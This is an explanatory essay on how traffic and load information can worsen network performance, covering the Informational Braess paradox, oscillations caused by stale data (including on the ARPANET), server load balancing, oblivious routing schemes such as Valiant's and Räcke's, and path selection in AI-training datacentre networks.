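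When the roads are separate, the guarantee can be proved by contradiction. Suppose the newly informed drivers' trips take longer after the news. Then every road they used before must have slowed, since otherwise they could return to it. The same is true of any other drivers whose trips now take longer. Drivers whose trips do not take longer cannot be on a road that has slowed, because that road would now take them longer than their old trip. So everyone now on the slowed roads was on one of them before, and the total traffic on those roads cannot have grown. But a separate road slows only if it carries more traffic, so the total must have grown, which is a contradiction. Proving the same for all linearly independent networks takes more work because routes can share links.

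The guarantee covers only the drivers who receive the information. Accurate information can still raise total travel time, even on Pigou's two roads, the simplest network in the safe class. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 drivers know only the wide road and 500 know only the narrow one. Total travel time is 750 driver-minutes, which is the optimum. If the first 500 learn of the narrow road, everyone takes it, and the total rises to 1,000. The newly informed drivers still take one minute, so this is not an Informational Braess' Paradox, but the other 500 drivers' journeys double from half a minute to a minute.

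Outside that class, the drivers who gain information can also end up worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example that has whole-number results when scaled to 17 drivers. Roads 1 and 2 lead from the start to a town, roads 3 and 4 lead from the town to the destination, and a bypass runs directly from the start to the destination. When *n* drivers use a road, the travel time is *n*/2 on road 1, *n* + 3 on road 2, 4*n*/3 on road 3, always 8 on road 4, and *n* on the bypass. Thirteen drivers initially know roads 2 and 3 and the bypass, then learn about road 1. The other four know roads 1 and 4 and the bypass throughout.

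| Route | Before: drivers | Before: cost each | After: drivers | After: cost each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads 1 and 4 | 4 | 10 | 0 | – |
| Roads 2 and 3 | 3 | 10 | 0 | – |
| Roads 1 and 3 | 0 | – | 6 | 11 |
| Bypass | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 17 | 170 | 17 | 187 |

At first, the thirteen drivers can gain by using road 1. A driver who switches to it from road 2 cuts their journey cost from 10 to 6.5, so the others on road 2 follow, and some drivers leave the bypass as well. Road 1 fills up, and the four drivers who had always used it move to the bypass. Before the news, those four were using road 4, where an extra driver delays nobody. Now road 4 is empty, the four are adding to the queue on the bypass, and every driver has a journey cost of 11.

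Without the bypass, this network would be two linearly independent pieces joined at the town, and learning about road 1 could not make the thirteen worse off. More networks are safe from the paradox when all the other drivers already know every link and the newly informed drivers learn the rest. In that case, the paradox requires a network in which two routes can run through the same link in opposite directions. Acemoglu and colleagues note that earlier work found Braess's original paradox to be possible in exactly these networks.

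They also put a limit on the harm. With linear delays, the total travel time at an information-constrained equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the lowest total possible given what each driver knows. Learning about more roads cannot raise that lowest total, so news of a road can raise the actual total by at most a third. In the example it rises by 10%. With steeper delays, the ratio has no fixed limit, as in Roughgarden and Tardos's setting. Some groups can also lose more than a third, as did the 500 drivers on Pigou's narrow road, whose journey times doubled.

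### Two routes with the same bad days

In both paradoxes, drivers move onto links shared by several routes. Lindsey, Daniel and colleagues (2014), in *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions*, studied the simpler case of two separate routes whose conditions vary with factors such as weather and accidents. Drivers either know only the probabilities of different conditions or learn the actual conditions on both routes before they leave. Information is more likely to do harm when conditions tend to be bad on both routes at the same time and the disruptions are similar in size. Harm is also more likely when the routes have noticeably different travel times without traffic and when delay rises more and more steeply as traffic increases.

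A made-up example shows how these conditions work together. Twenty drivers choose between a short route and a long one. On a good day, the travel time is *x*² on the short route and 240 + *x*² on the long route, where *x* is the number of drivers on that route. On a bad day, the *x*² becomes 3*x*² on both routes. Good and bad days are equally likely.

| | Drivers on short route | Total, good day | Total, bad day | Average total |
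|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 13 | 4,220 | 9,300 | 6,760 |
| News | 16 good, 12 bad | 5,120 | 8,640 | 6,880 |

Too many drivers use the short route to begin with, because they ignore the delay they cause there. On good days a planner would put 12 drivers on it, but the good news raises the number from 13 to 16. On bad days the news moves one driver off it, which saves 660, less than the 900 lost on good days.

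Suppose instead that each route has good and bad days independently of the other, with the same odds as before. Without news, the drivers split as before and the average total is again 6,760. With news, it falls to about 6,470, because drivers often learn which route is running well, and the gain from moving to it usually outweighs the added crowding. When both routes are good or bad together, the news can't help drivers pick the better one.

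Correlation alone does not make news harmful. If the routes in the example were equally long, ten drivers would take each route every day, and news would change nothing. If delays rose in proportion to *x* rather than *x*², and both routes stayed in use, news would change the totals on good and bad days but not their average.

In a companion paper with the same title, Rapoport, Gisches and colleagues (2014) adapted the theory to small groups and tested it in the laboratory. As the theory predicted, news raised total cost when the capacities of two unequal routes rose and fell together, and lowered it when they varied independently. Because the same kind of news had opposite effects in the two conditions, it would be hard to blame the harm on people failing to understand the reports. Rapoport and colleagues also found that people who changed route more often earned less.

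These predictions assume that drivers without news care only about average travel time. *Effect of Pre-Trip Information in a Traffic Network with Stochastic Travel Conditions* (2025) relaxes that assumption by modelling cautious drivers, who allow extra time for a route whose travel time varies and so lean towards the steadier route. News removes the uncertainty that made them cautious, so how much it helps depends partly on how well their caution had already divided the traffic. For drivers who care only about averages, Lindsey and colleagues had found that news always helps if delays are linear and the routes vary independently. With other attitudes to risk, uninformed drivers divide differently between the routes, and may by luck already be at the split with the lowest expected total travel time.

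### How rare is the harm?

The main objection to this view is that its examples may be rare, since theorists chose the networks and numbers to produce harm. Wijayaratna and colleagues accept that information provided during a journey generally reduces travel costs. They attribute the paradox to particular network structures and recommend checking for these structures before installing an information system.

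Acemoglu and colleagues reply that few real road networks belong to their safe class, so the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. They also show that wherever the paradox is possible, it occurs for infinitely many delay functions, so it doesn't depend on one exact set of numbers. They leave open how likely those functions are, so the paradox could still be rare. Their proof also takes a small harmful network inside the larger one and assumes that nobody knows about the extra roads between its junctions. Real drivers who knew those roads might use them and avoid the harm.

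Research on Braess's paradox offers some indirect support. *The Prevalence of Paradoxes in Transportation Equilibrium Problems* describes a related paradox, in which worse congestion on one route makes drivers abandon a different one, and explains why such effects should be common. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox*, describe Braess's paradox as appearing "rather generically" in transport networks. Where it appears, telling drivers about a road they didn't know existed can also do harm, but this is weaker evidence about the effect of reporting incidents on roads they already know.

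In the twelve-driver network, the sign at C does harm at any incident frequency above zero and below 100%, but changing the number of drivers can remove or reverse the effect. If incidents occur one day in five and fractional drivers are allowed, the sign lowers the total when there are fewer than about seven drivers. With four, the total falls from 51.2 to 40, because the crossing is worth using when it is clear and there are few other drivers to delay. The sign raises the total between about 7 and 18 drivers. From 18 upwards it makes no difference, because B-D is already too busy for the crossing to be worth using. The same sign could therefore help early in the morning, do harm as traffic builds and have no effect at the peak.

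## The view that information harms when agents react together to old data

The sign in the twelve-driver network did harm because the drivers who used it ignored the delay they caused others. Agents can herd on stale information without any such conflict of interest, as the 18 drivers did when they chose between two equal routes using yesterday's figures. The next report shows that the route they chose is overloaded, so the agents may all move back and repeat the mistake.

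*Predicting oscillations in complex networks with delayed feedback* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes delayed feedback as a key driver of oscillation in systems other than traffic, from gene networks to ecosystems.

### Two identical links

Suppose two identical links carry all the traffic between two points, and the delay on each equals its share of the traffic. An even split is both the user equilibrium and the system optimum, so any lasting excess delay must come from timing. If one link carries ½ + *d* of the traffic and the other ½ − *d*, the average delay is (½ + *d*)² + (½ − *d*)², or ½ + 2*d*².

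Each period the agents see a report of the deviation, and some of them leave the link reported as busier. The share of traffic that moves is *k* times the reported deviation, so *k* measures the strength of the response. At *k* = 1 the agents correct the reported imbalance exactly. At *k* = 2 they create an equal imbalance on the other link.

With fresh data, d(t+1) = d(t) − k d(t) = (1 − k) d(t). The deviation is multiplied by 1 − *k* each period, so it shrinks toward zero if *k* is between 0 and 2.

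With data one period old, d(t+1) = d(t) − k d(t−1). To find out when this settles, try a solution in which the deviation is multiplied by the same number *z* every period. Substituting d(t) = zᵗ gives z² − z + k = 0, and the traffic settles only if both roots are smaller than 1 in size. The product of the roots is *k*. When *k* is above ¼ they are a pair of complex numbers of equal size, √k, which means that the deviation swings from side to side and the swings grow or shrink by a factor of about √k per period. They shrink only if *k* is below 1. (When *k* is between 0 and ¼, both roots are real and between 0 and 1, and the traffic settles without swinging.)

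The table shows both cases with *k* = 1.5 and a starting deviation of 0.1. In the second case, the deviation was also 0.1 in the period before the start.

| Period | Deviation, fresh data | Deviation, data one period old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
| 2 | 0.025 | −0.200 |
| 3 | −0.013 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.175 |
| 5 | −0.003 | 0.363 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.100 |
| 7 | −0.001 | −0.444 |
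| 8 | 0.000 | −0.500 |

The two cases first differ in period 2. By then the second link is already the busier one, but agents with old data are still responding to the original imbalance and send it even more traffic. In period 8 the formula gives −0.594, which would mean a negative load on the first link, so all the traffic is on the second. After a few more swings the traffic settles into a five-period cycle, with one link empty in three of the five periods. The average delay over the cycle is about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for an even split.

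Without reports, the agents would have left the deviation at 0.1, with an average delay of 0.52, so old data made them much worse off than no data would have. But with *k* = 0.5, the same data would have removed the imbalance.

The right response to a report depends on how old it is and how many other agents are about to act on it, and an agent may know neither. A team that knew the age of its data would choose a smaller *k*, so someone who believes that more information helps can fairly blame the response rather than the information. At *k* = 1, agents reach an even split in one step if their data are fresh, but swing back and forth forever if the data are one period old. The limit on *k* falls further as the data age, to about 0.62 for data two periods old and 0.15 for data ten periods old.

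### The ARPANET

Engineers met this problem at full scale on the ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet. Khanna and Zinky (1989), in *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric*, describe three attempts to route its packets by current conditions. In the first algorithm, designed in 1969, neighbouring nodes exchanged tables of estimated distances every two-thirds of a second. Each link's distance was the length of its queue at that moment plus a constant. Queues changed so quickly that this distance predicted delay poorly, and packets could get caught in persistent loops.

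A new routing algorithm went into service in May 1979. Every node had a full map of the network and computed the paths with the least total delay, using each link's average packet delay over ten seconds. A node sent out a new figure when the average had changed enough, and at least every 50 seconds. Routes were free of loops and more stable than before.

This worked well in light traffic, when most of the delay on a link was the fixed time needed to transmit a packet and carry it down the line. Rerouting hardly changed that delay, so the last report was a good forecast. In heavy traffic, most of the delay came from queues, which depended on how many routes used the link, so once every node had rerouted in response to a report, the report was no longer accurate.

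Khanna and Zinky illustrate the result with two regions joined by two equal links, A and B. Suppose most routes between the regions use A. The reported delay on A is long, so all the nodes switch to B. The next report shows a long delay on B and a short one on A, so they all switch back. The traffic keeps switching until its volume falls, and meanwhile half the capacity between the regions stands idle. The switching can also spread congestion to other links and send packets on needlessly long paths. It triggers more updates, which take up bandwidth and processor time.

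Three features made the nodes' response too strong. First, the reported cost of a busy 9.6 kb/s line could be 127 times that of a quiet 56 kb/s line, so a node might in principle prefer a path of 127 links to a single link. Second, nothing limited how much a link's reported cost could change from one report to the next. Third, the nodes gave updates high priority, so they all rerouted at the same time.

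Khanna and Zinky used the network's map and peak traffic from July 1987 to estimate how an average link's traffic would respond to its reported cost. They measured cost in hops, where one hop is the cost of an ordinary link. A link that reported a cost of four hops would lose over 90% of its traffic, and under the delay-based system a link would report that cost once it was only 75% full.

Their revision, installed in July 1987, changed only the cost a link reported. The software converted the measured delay into an estimate of how full the link was, then averaged this with the previous estimate. For a standard 56 kb/s land line, the cost stayed at its minimum until the line was half full and never rose above three times the minimum. A busy line could therefore push traffic onto a detour of at most two extra links. Each report could change the cost by only a little more than half a hop. A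 line that had just come into service started at its maximum cost, so traffic moved onto it gradually. A link that was 75% full would report a cost of two hops and lose less than 30% of its traffic.

In terms of the two-link model, the revision reduced *k*. It averaged in earlier estimates, which made the data older rather than fresher. It also did not stagger the nodes' responses. Packets carried only their destination, so nodes working from different costs could have sent them in loops.

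| Peak hours | May 1987 | August 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between nodes (kb/s) | 366 | 414 |
| Round-trip delay (milliseconds) | 635 | 339 |
| Average path taken (links) | 4.91 | 3.70 |
| Average shortest possible path (links) | 3.97 | 3.24 |
| Time between updates from a node (seconds) | 22.1 | 26.3 |

Delay fell by almost half although traffic rose by 13%, and the network dropped far fewer packets because of congestion. This compares one network before and after a change, so other differences may have contributed. A different traffic pattern certainly did, because it made the shortest possible paths 18% shorter in August. Khanna and Zinky attribute part of the improvement to the shorter paths but most of it to steadier routes and better sharing of the load.

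The ARPANET also combined bad timing with selfish routing. Its nodes had a single operator and no interests of their own, but the old system chose the quickest path for each packet "without regard to how its choice will affect other users", as a selfish driver would. The revised metric kept more traffic on busy links and was designed to give the average route a good path, so some of the gain may have come from correcting this selfishness rather than from damping the swings.

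### Gradual rerouting

In *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information*, Fischer and Vöcking (2005) proved that agents can avoid oscillation in networks of any shape by responding more gently to old data. In their model, a very large number of agents occasionally compare their path with another, using a bulletin board that lists the delay on every link and changes only at fixed intervals. If agents always switch to the better path, the traffic can oscillate however often the board is updated. If they instead switch with a probability that depends on how much better the other path looks, the traffic converges to a user equilibrium, as long as the updates are not too far apart. Fischer and Vöcking also found that oscillation is harder to avoid when delays rise steeply with traffic and when information is old.

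Agents who always take the better path keep overshooting because they respond as strongly to a tiny difference as to a large one. This is consistent with the two-link model, where the response shrinks along with the imbalance, so even a fairly strong response settles if the data are fresh enough.

However, the overshoot may be too small to matter. *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (Scherrer and Perrig, 2020) analyses two identical paths. Users check the delays at random moments, on average *r* times per unit of time, using data of age *T*. If they always choose the path that looked quicker, the traffic oscillates at any *T* above zero, and the busier path's share peaks at 1 − 1/(2eʳᵀ). With *r* = 0.3 and *T* = 2, each path's share swings between about 27% and 73%. With data a hundred times fresher (*T* = 0.02), it swings only between about 49.7% and 50.3%.

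Scherrer and Perrig also examined a version of Fischer and Vöcking's gradual rule, in which the probability of switching is a constant *μ* times the difference in delay. They set *r* = 1 and *T* = 2 and began with all the traffic on one path. With *μ* = 1 the swings never died out. With *μ* = 0.5 the traffic overshot the even split but eventually settled, and with *μ* = 0.1 it approached the even split without overshooting.

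Near the even split, when delay is proportional to traffic, the deviation changes at a rate of −*μr* times its value a time *T* earlier. It dies out only if *μrT* is below π/2, or about 1.57. The three cases fit this condition, with *μrT* equal to 2, 1 and 0.2. The condition limits how much agents can reroute before their data reflect the change, so they can respond twice as fast if their data are half as old. The limit is tighter when delay rises more steeply with traffic, because the same imbalance then produces a bigger difference in delay and a stronger response.

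When users respond gradually, a real imbalance lasts longer. A user who switches at once while everybody else switches slowly also gets more time on the quicker path. Scherrer and Perrig therefore conclude that selfish users won't keep to a gradual rule unless the network gives them a reason to. Bad timing can do harm even when users' interests don't conflict, but a conflict of interest can keep users from adopting the gradual response that would fix the problem.

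Two proposed mechanisms, FLOSS and CROSS, let a network operator enforce restraint. Under FLOSS, users register for a path, and in each interval the operator lets only a limited share of them move from the slower path to the quicker one. When a path fails, however, its users cannot leave immediately. CROSS lets users register for a backup path but penalizes switching. An operator that programs all the routers itself, as on the ARPANET, can instead install a rule that shifts traffic gradually.

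### Choosing between two random queues

Choosing a server for a computing job is much like choosing among parallel roads as a driver. A job that joins a long queue waits longer and delays the jobs that arrive after it. Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* compares three rules for choosing a server when a bulletin board shows the length of every queue but is updated only every *T* units of time, where one unit is the average time a server needs for a job. The rules are to pick a server at random, pick the shortest of a few randomly chosen queues, or join the shortest queue on the board.

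Joining the shortest queue was the best of these rules when the data were current, but it soon became worse than picking at random as the data aged, especially when the servers were busy. In simulations of 100 servers at 90% of capacity, this happened even when *T* was very small. Choosing the shorter of two random queues was best over a wide range of *T*, and often substantially better than choosing the shortest of three. A purely random choice was best only when the data were very old.

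A rough calculation shows why. At 90% of capacity, 90 jobs arrive at the 100 servers in each unit of time. Suppose the board shows five idle servers and stays unchanged for one unit. If every job goes to a server that looks idle, each of the five receives about 18 jobs but can finish only about one. Mitzenmacher calls this herd behaviour and compares it to the rush when a supermarket announces a new checkout. If each job instead goes to whichever of two random servers looks less busy, any given server is sampled for only 2% of jobs, so it receives at most 1.8 jobs on average, even if the board shows it as idle.

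Sampling makes the herd smaller but doesn't eliminate it. A server that receives 1.8 jobs per unit of time and finishes one will still build up a queue if the board stays unchanged for long enough. With samples of three, it receives 2.7. Purely random choice sends each server 0.9 jobs, which it can handle, so random choice eventually performs better than sampling as the data get older.

Using little or no load information can also hurt performance, because a system may miss the chance to avoid busy machines (Dahlin, 1998). Diwan, Raghavan and Upfal (2026) simulated 1,000 servers at 95% load with perfectly current data in *Balanced allocation*, which draws on experience of running cloud services at Google. Sending each job to a random server left an average of 18.75 jobs at each server, compared with 3.24 when jobs went to the shorter of two queues and 2.11 when they went to the shortest of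 four. The longest queue had about 136 jobs under random choice and about seven with a choice of two.

Random choice also performed poorly during sudden bursts of work, such as those breaking news can cause. When the simulation included four bursts, the average rose to about 32 jobs per server under random choice but hardly changed with samples of four.

Both approaches are in use. Gmail and Dynamo, Amazon's storage system, use a fixed formula to pick a server for each user or transaction, which Diwan and colleagues treat as equivalent to a random choice. They say production systems commonly sample two or more servers, and cite the web server NGINX as an example. Very large services also split the decision in two, for instance by choosing a region and then a server within it, so that no single balancer has to track every machine.

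Old data remain a problem at this scale because information takes time to travel between servers around the world. Diwan and colleagues confirmed in simulations that larger samples can then give worse results, and they looked for the points at which an operator should switch to a smaller sample. Larger samples were more resilient when the data were imprecise and the balancer chose at random between queues of similar length because it could not tell them apart. This is probably because random choices between similar queues spread jobs out, whereas an old report sends them all the same way.

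### Random timing and different views

If agents herd because they all respond together, spreading their decisions over time should help. In the two-link model, suppose only half the agents, picked at random, respond to each report. The strength of the response then falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the traffic settles even with data one period old.

Random timing is not always enough, though. In the late 1980s Jeffrey Kephart, Tad Hogg and Bernardo Huberman studied what they called computational ecosystems, in which many programs compete for shared resources with nobody in charge. Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, give the basic equation for two resources:

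df/dt = −α(f − ρ)

Here *f* is the fraction of agents using the first resource. Agents reconsider their choice at random times, at an average rate *α*, and each time prefer the first resource with probability *ρ*. They sometimes misjudge which resource is better, so *ρ* rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the first resource's advantage grows.

With no delay in the data and no errors of judgement, the agents settle where both resources give the same payoff. If *ρ* depends on how many agents used each resource some time ago, *f* can oscillate, or vary chaotically without ever settling or repeating, and every agent can end up with a lower payoff. This can happen even if no two agents act at the same instant, because many of them may reconsider before the data reflect earlier choices, and so act on much the same outdated information.

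Hogg and Huberman found that the system could recover if agents used data of different ages and gradually adopted whichever strategies performed best. Youssefmir and Huberman describe an example with 100 strategies that used data between 5 and 45 time units old. At first, 99% of the agents used the freshest data, and their choices were chaotic. As agents moved to other strategies, including ones with older data, the system stabilized. An agent benefits from being slightly better informed than the others, but this advantage disappears when they all have the same information.

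Even with this remedy, simulations with 5,000 agents alternated between long calm periods and sudden bursts of instability. Many mixes of strategies kept the system stable, and none performed better than the others during a calm period, so the agents drifted randomly among them until they reached an unstable mix. When agents changed strategy more often, the system recovered from bursts sooner but had them more often.

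Mitzenmacher found a similar benefit from variety. Joining the shortest queue worked badly when every job used queue lengths from exactly *T* ago, but far better when the age of the data varied at random from job to job, with the same average *T*. Jobs that arrived close together then had different data and went to different servers, and some had very recent data. *Handling emergent resource use oscillations* (Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam, 2005) goes further and proposes deliberately giving some agents wrong information, to stop oscillations among cooperating programs whose status reports arrive late.

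If different views help, communication could do harm by making views more alike. *Adaptive Load Balancing* (Schaerf, Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) tested this with 100 simulated agents that sent jobs to five shared resources. The resources had capacities of 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10, and each divided its capacity equally among its current jobs. Each agent knew only how long its own past jobs had taken. It used these times to estimate each resource's performance, giving extra weight to recent jobs, and usually chose a resource with a good record.

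Schaerf and colleagues then put the agents in groups of 2 to 20 and had each agent base its choice on the average of its group's estimates. With the settings that had worked best without sharing, agents that shared did considerably worse than agents that didn't. After careful tuning, they did as well, but no better. The group average changed slowly, so it was a poorer guide to changing loads. It also led agents in the same group to favor the same resource and crowd onto it.

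This is good evidence that sharing past experience can fail to help, but it doesn't show whether the cause is bad timing, conflicting interests or both. Schaerf and colleagues give selfishness as part of the explanation. In another test, 20 agents shared their estimates and the other 80 did not. The sharers needed about 63.1 units of time per 1,000 units of work, and the others needed about 65.3. Sharing therefore helped a small group, which could exploit the best resources while the others spread out, even though it did not help when every agent shared.

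### Fresher data

In the same experiment, the average time was 48.1 when every agent could check how busy each resource was at that moment and choose the least crowded. It was 69.2 under the best fixed assignment of agents to resources, and in between when agents learned from their own past jobs. The agents with current data did not harm the others either. When ten of them joined 90 agents that relied on their own experience, the ten averaged 47.2 and the 90 averaged 62.3. The 90 did somewhat worse when the ten newcomers also relied on past results and always chose the resource with the best record. The ten with current data kept the load even for everybody by going wherever there was spare capacity.

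Frequent updates can require a lot of communication, since every server has to report to every user. Mitzenmacher tested a way to keep a board current with less communication. Each arriving job adds itself to the figure for the server it has chosen, and the next job sees the new figure. Completed jobs still disappear from the board only at the regular updates, so the board is wrong about how much work the servers have finished. But it immediately shows where other jobs have just gone, which is enough to stop them from all crowding onto the same servers. An internet service called TranSend, whose developers had noticed rapid swings in its queues, used essentially this method. In simulations with 100 servers and long gaps between updates, the method did substantially better than choosing between two random queues. However, it needs a central board that every job can read and change, whereas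 a job that samples two queues needs only the figures for those two.

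## The view that fixed or random routes are good enough

Routes that ignore current traffic could not have produced the ARPANET's oscillations, because no traffic would have moved in response to reports. But ignoring traffic has drawbacks, such as the long queues that built up when Diwan and colleagues sent jobs to random servers. Researchers who study oblivious routing argue that careful design keeps these drawbacks small, which would make current data unnecessary even where it does no harm.

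### Why one fixed path per pair can fail

The hypercube is a standard test network for routing rules. In a hypercube with 1,024 nodes, each node has a 10-bit address. A link joins two nodes if their addresses differ in exactly one bit, so every node has 10 links and no two nodes are more than 10 links apart. In this example, each node sends one packet and receives one, a pattern called a permutation. A link can carry one packet in each direction per step.

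A simple fixed rule is to correct the wrong bits of the address from left to right. Suppose each packet's destination is its starting address with the two halves swapped, so the packet from 11010 00111 must reach 00111 11010. After correcting the first five bits, it is at 00111 00111. Every other packet whose starting address ends in 00111 also goes through that node. There are 32 such packets in total, including the one that starts there and does not need to move. The same happens at all 32 nodes whose two halves are equal, so all 1,024 packets pass through just 32 nodes.

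Of the 31 packets that leave such a node, 16 must correct the sixth bit next, so they all need the same link. The average link carries only half a packet in total. *Uses of randomness in computation* (2010) gives another bad pattern for this rule, in which each destination is the starting address written backwards.

Correcting the bits in a different order would handle the swap but fail on another permutation. An adversary only has to exchange the five bits the rule corrects early with the five it corrects late.

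Borodin and Hopcroft proved that every rule that gives each source and destination one fixed path can cause congestion. In a network of *n* nodes with at most Δ links each, any such rule has some permutation that puts a load of order √n/Δ^(3/2) on a single link. Kaklamanis and colleagues later raised this bound to √n/Δ, as *Compact Oblivious Routing in Weighted Graphs* recounts.

The sharper bound follows from a counting argument. Call a link busy for a destination if at least *k* of the fixed paths to that destination use it. Any other path to that destination must eventually join the busy links, and it arrives over a link that fewer than *k* paths use. Each node has at most Δ links, which limits how many paths can join this way, so each destination needs at least n/(2Δk) busy links to accommodate all *n* sources. The network has at most nΔ/2 links in total, so some link is busy for at least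 n/(Δ²k) destinations. With k = √n/Δ, that number is also *k*. Each of these *k* destinations has at least *k* sources whose paths use the link, so the adversary can give each destination a different one and send all *k* packets across the same link.

### Valiant's random detour

Valiant and Brebner avoided the bound by randomizing the routes. For each packet, the sender picks one of the 1,024 nodes at random, without regard to the destination. The packet goes to that node by correcting bits from left to right, then to its real destination by the same rule.

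The trip to the random node doesn't depend on the packet's destination, so no pattern of destinations can cause congestion on it. Each packet corrects five bits on average, and by symmetry the expected load on every link is half a packet. The trip from the random node to the destination mirrors the first and has the same expected loads. The busiest link usually carries four or five packets in each half of the journey, compared with 16 under the swap. The chance that any link carries seven or more in a given half is below 1%.

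*An Assertion-Based Program Logic for Probabilistic Programs* (2018) gives the standard proof that this finishes quickly. If addresses have *D* bits, a packet shares a link with at most *D*/2 other packets on average in each half of its journey. Because the packets choose independently, this number is very likely to stay below 3*D*. Each half then takes at most 4*D* steps, *D* for moving and 3*D* for waiting, so the whole journey takes at most 8*D* steps.

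| Address bits | Nodes | Fixed rule with swapped halves takes at least | Valiant's scheme takes at most, with high probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 steps | 80 steps |
| 20 | about 1 million | 512 steps | 160 steps |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 16,384 steps | 240 steps |

The guarantee does not help with 1,024 nodes, although typical journeys are much shorter than 80 steps. It helps in much larger networks, because the time grows with the number of bits rather than with the square root of the number of nodes. *Oblivious Routing via Random Walks* (2017) describes the method as classical and widely applied.

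The detours make paths longer. A direct trip between two random nodes of the 1,024 crosses five links on average, and a trip with a detour crosses ten. A packet for a neighboring node also crosses ten links on average, instead of one. When traffic is already even, the detours double the load with no benefit, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to give up about half of the network's capacity.

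The operator also has to keep drawing new intermediate nodes at random. If it drew one node for each pair and kept it permanently, the routes would be deterministic and some permutation would again overload them.

Commuters would have little reason to accept such a scheme. If a navigation app sent each driver on a detour through a random suburb, any one driver would save time by driving straight to work while the others took their detours. Random detours suit networks whose operator sets the routes, as a company does in its own data centre.

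### Räcke's theorem

Valiant's scheme depends on the symmetry of the hypercube, which few real networks have. Räcke proved that every undirected network has a random routing scheme, fixed before the demand is known, that keeps the load on the most congested link within a factor of order log³ *n* of the best possible with full knowledge of the demand. His later scheme reduced the factor to order log *n*.

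The later scheme represents the network by a collection of trees. A tree has only one route between any two nodes, and each link of the tree stands for a path in the real network. The sender picks a tree at random with fixed probabilities, and the packet follows that tree's route. A single tree may overload some links, but different trees load different links, and the probabilities balance the load across the network.

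No scheme can improve on a factor of log *n* in general. *Compact Oblivious Routing in Weighted Graphs* traces this limit to a result about online routing on grids, where a router can look at all the current loads but must place each request before it sees the next. In the worst case, then, current traffic data cannot reduce the log *n* factor by more than a constant multiple, and a larger reduction would require knowledge of future demand.

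For an operator, though, a logarithmic factor is large. The logarithm of 1,024 to base 2 is 10, and the theorem allows a further constant factor. If the best routing would fill the busiest link to 40% of its capacity, a factor of 10 allows a load of four times the capacity. The explicit guarantees in *Oblivious Routing via Random Walks* are of similar size, such as 12 for a network with a link between every pair of nodes. Such guarantees are too loose to guide equipment purchases. The theorem rules out a gap from the best routing that grows with the square root of the network's size, but the usual gap has to be measured.

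### Fixed paths with adjustable shares

Semi-oblivious routing fixes a few paths in advance for each pair of nodes and adapts only the share of traffic sent along each path. This suits large networks because a sender can change its shares within seconds, while installing a new path means updating tables on switches that may be continents apart.

Kumar, Yuan and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Oblivious Traffic Engineering*, built a system of this kind called SMORE. It takes its paths from Räcke's scheme, and a central controller adjusts the sending rates. They compared it with systems that use shortest paths, which overload bottleneck links, and with systems that compute the least congested paths for the expected demand, which perform poorly when demand is not as expected. The paper reports that in experiments on many networks, including the production backbone of a large content provider, SMORE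 achieved "near-optimal performance" and was much more robust than existing systems.

SMORE used four paths per pair, although at the time nobody could prove that so few were enough. Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and Leighton had shown that even a very large set of fixed paths could not bring the worst-case factor much below log *n*, so adjusting the share of traffic on each path seemed to add little to what Räcke's scheme already offered.

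Zuzic, Haeupler and Roeyskoe (2023), in *Sparse Semi-Oblivious Routing*, showed that the advantage is needing only a few paths. They sample a small number of paths for each pair from any good oblivious scheme. With about log *n* sampled paths, the worst link load is at most a power of log *n* times the best possible. With a smaller number α, the factor is at most *n* raised to a power proportional to 1/α, so doubling α reduces the guaranteed factor to its square root. If the share of traffic on each path is also fixed, the factor cannot fall below roughly √n/α on some networks, and doubling α at best halves it.

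The proof is difficult because one sample of paths has to work for every possible demand, and there are exponentially many demands. For a given demand, Zuzic and colleagues imagine sending every packet along all of its candidate paths at once. They delete each overloaded link, along with the candidate paths that cross it, and show that enough paths almost always remain to carry the traffic. The chance of failure for each demand is so small that the sum over all demands is below one, so some sample must work for all of them.

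This design still uses current data, but a bad report can only shift traffic among a few paths chosen for their diversity.

### Networks for AI training

Data centres that train AI models have become a large-scale test of these ideas. Training alternates between computation and communication among thousands of processors (GPUs), and each round of communication lasts until the slowest transfer finishes. One operator controls the network, so conflicts of interest hardly arise. The usual layout is a fat tree, in which packets climb through layers of switches and then descend. A packet can take many routes up, but the top switch it reaches determines its route down to its destination.

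The older method is fixed hashing, known as ECMP. Each switch applies a formula to the addresses in a packet's header, so all packets of one connection follow the same path. Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations*, calculate the risk of collisions for a small fat tree with 16 paths between distant nodes. Two connections have a 6.25% chance of sharing a path, and each then gets half the bandwidth. With more connections, collisions become practically certain. If 16 connections choose independently among 16 paths, the chance that no two share a path is about one in a million. A single fixed path has the same weakness, and AI training makes it worse because every node waits for the slowest connection.

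*NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 64 machines. Under fixed hashing, the median speed between pairs was 300 gigabits per second, but some pairs fell to 25. With NVIDIA's own congestion-aware switches, 99% of pairs got at least 377, or 98% of the maximum. The two setups also controlled sending rates differently, so routing may not explain the whole gap.

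Operators have therefore been moving away from fixed hashing in different ways. *Load Balancing for AI Training Workloads* (McClure, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists an improved form of hashing at Meta (which described its network in 2024), random spraying at Alibaba, and congestion-aware switches at ByteDance and NVIDIA.

Spraying sends each packet of a connection along a different path, often at random. It is close to Valiant's scheme, with the top switch as the random intermediate node. It avoids the main drawback of Valiant's scheme, which is longer paths, because a packet between distant parts of a fat tree has to pass through a top switch anyway. However, packets arrive out of order, which older network cards could not handle.

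McClure and colleagues simulated seven methods on a 128-node fat tree. When every node sent data to every other, all the spraying methods finished within 1% of the shortest possible time, whether or not they used congestion information. They exceeded that time by more when each node sent to just one other node, but still differed little from one another as long as no links failed.

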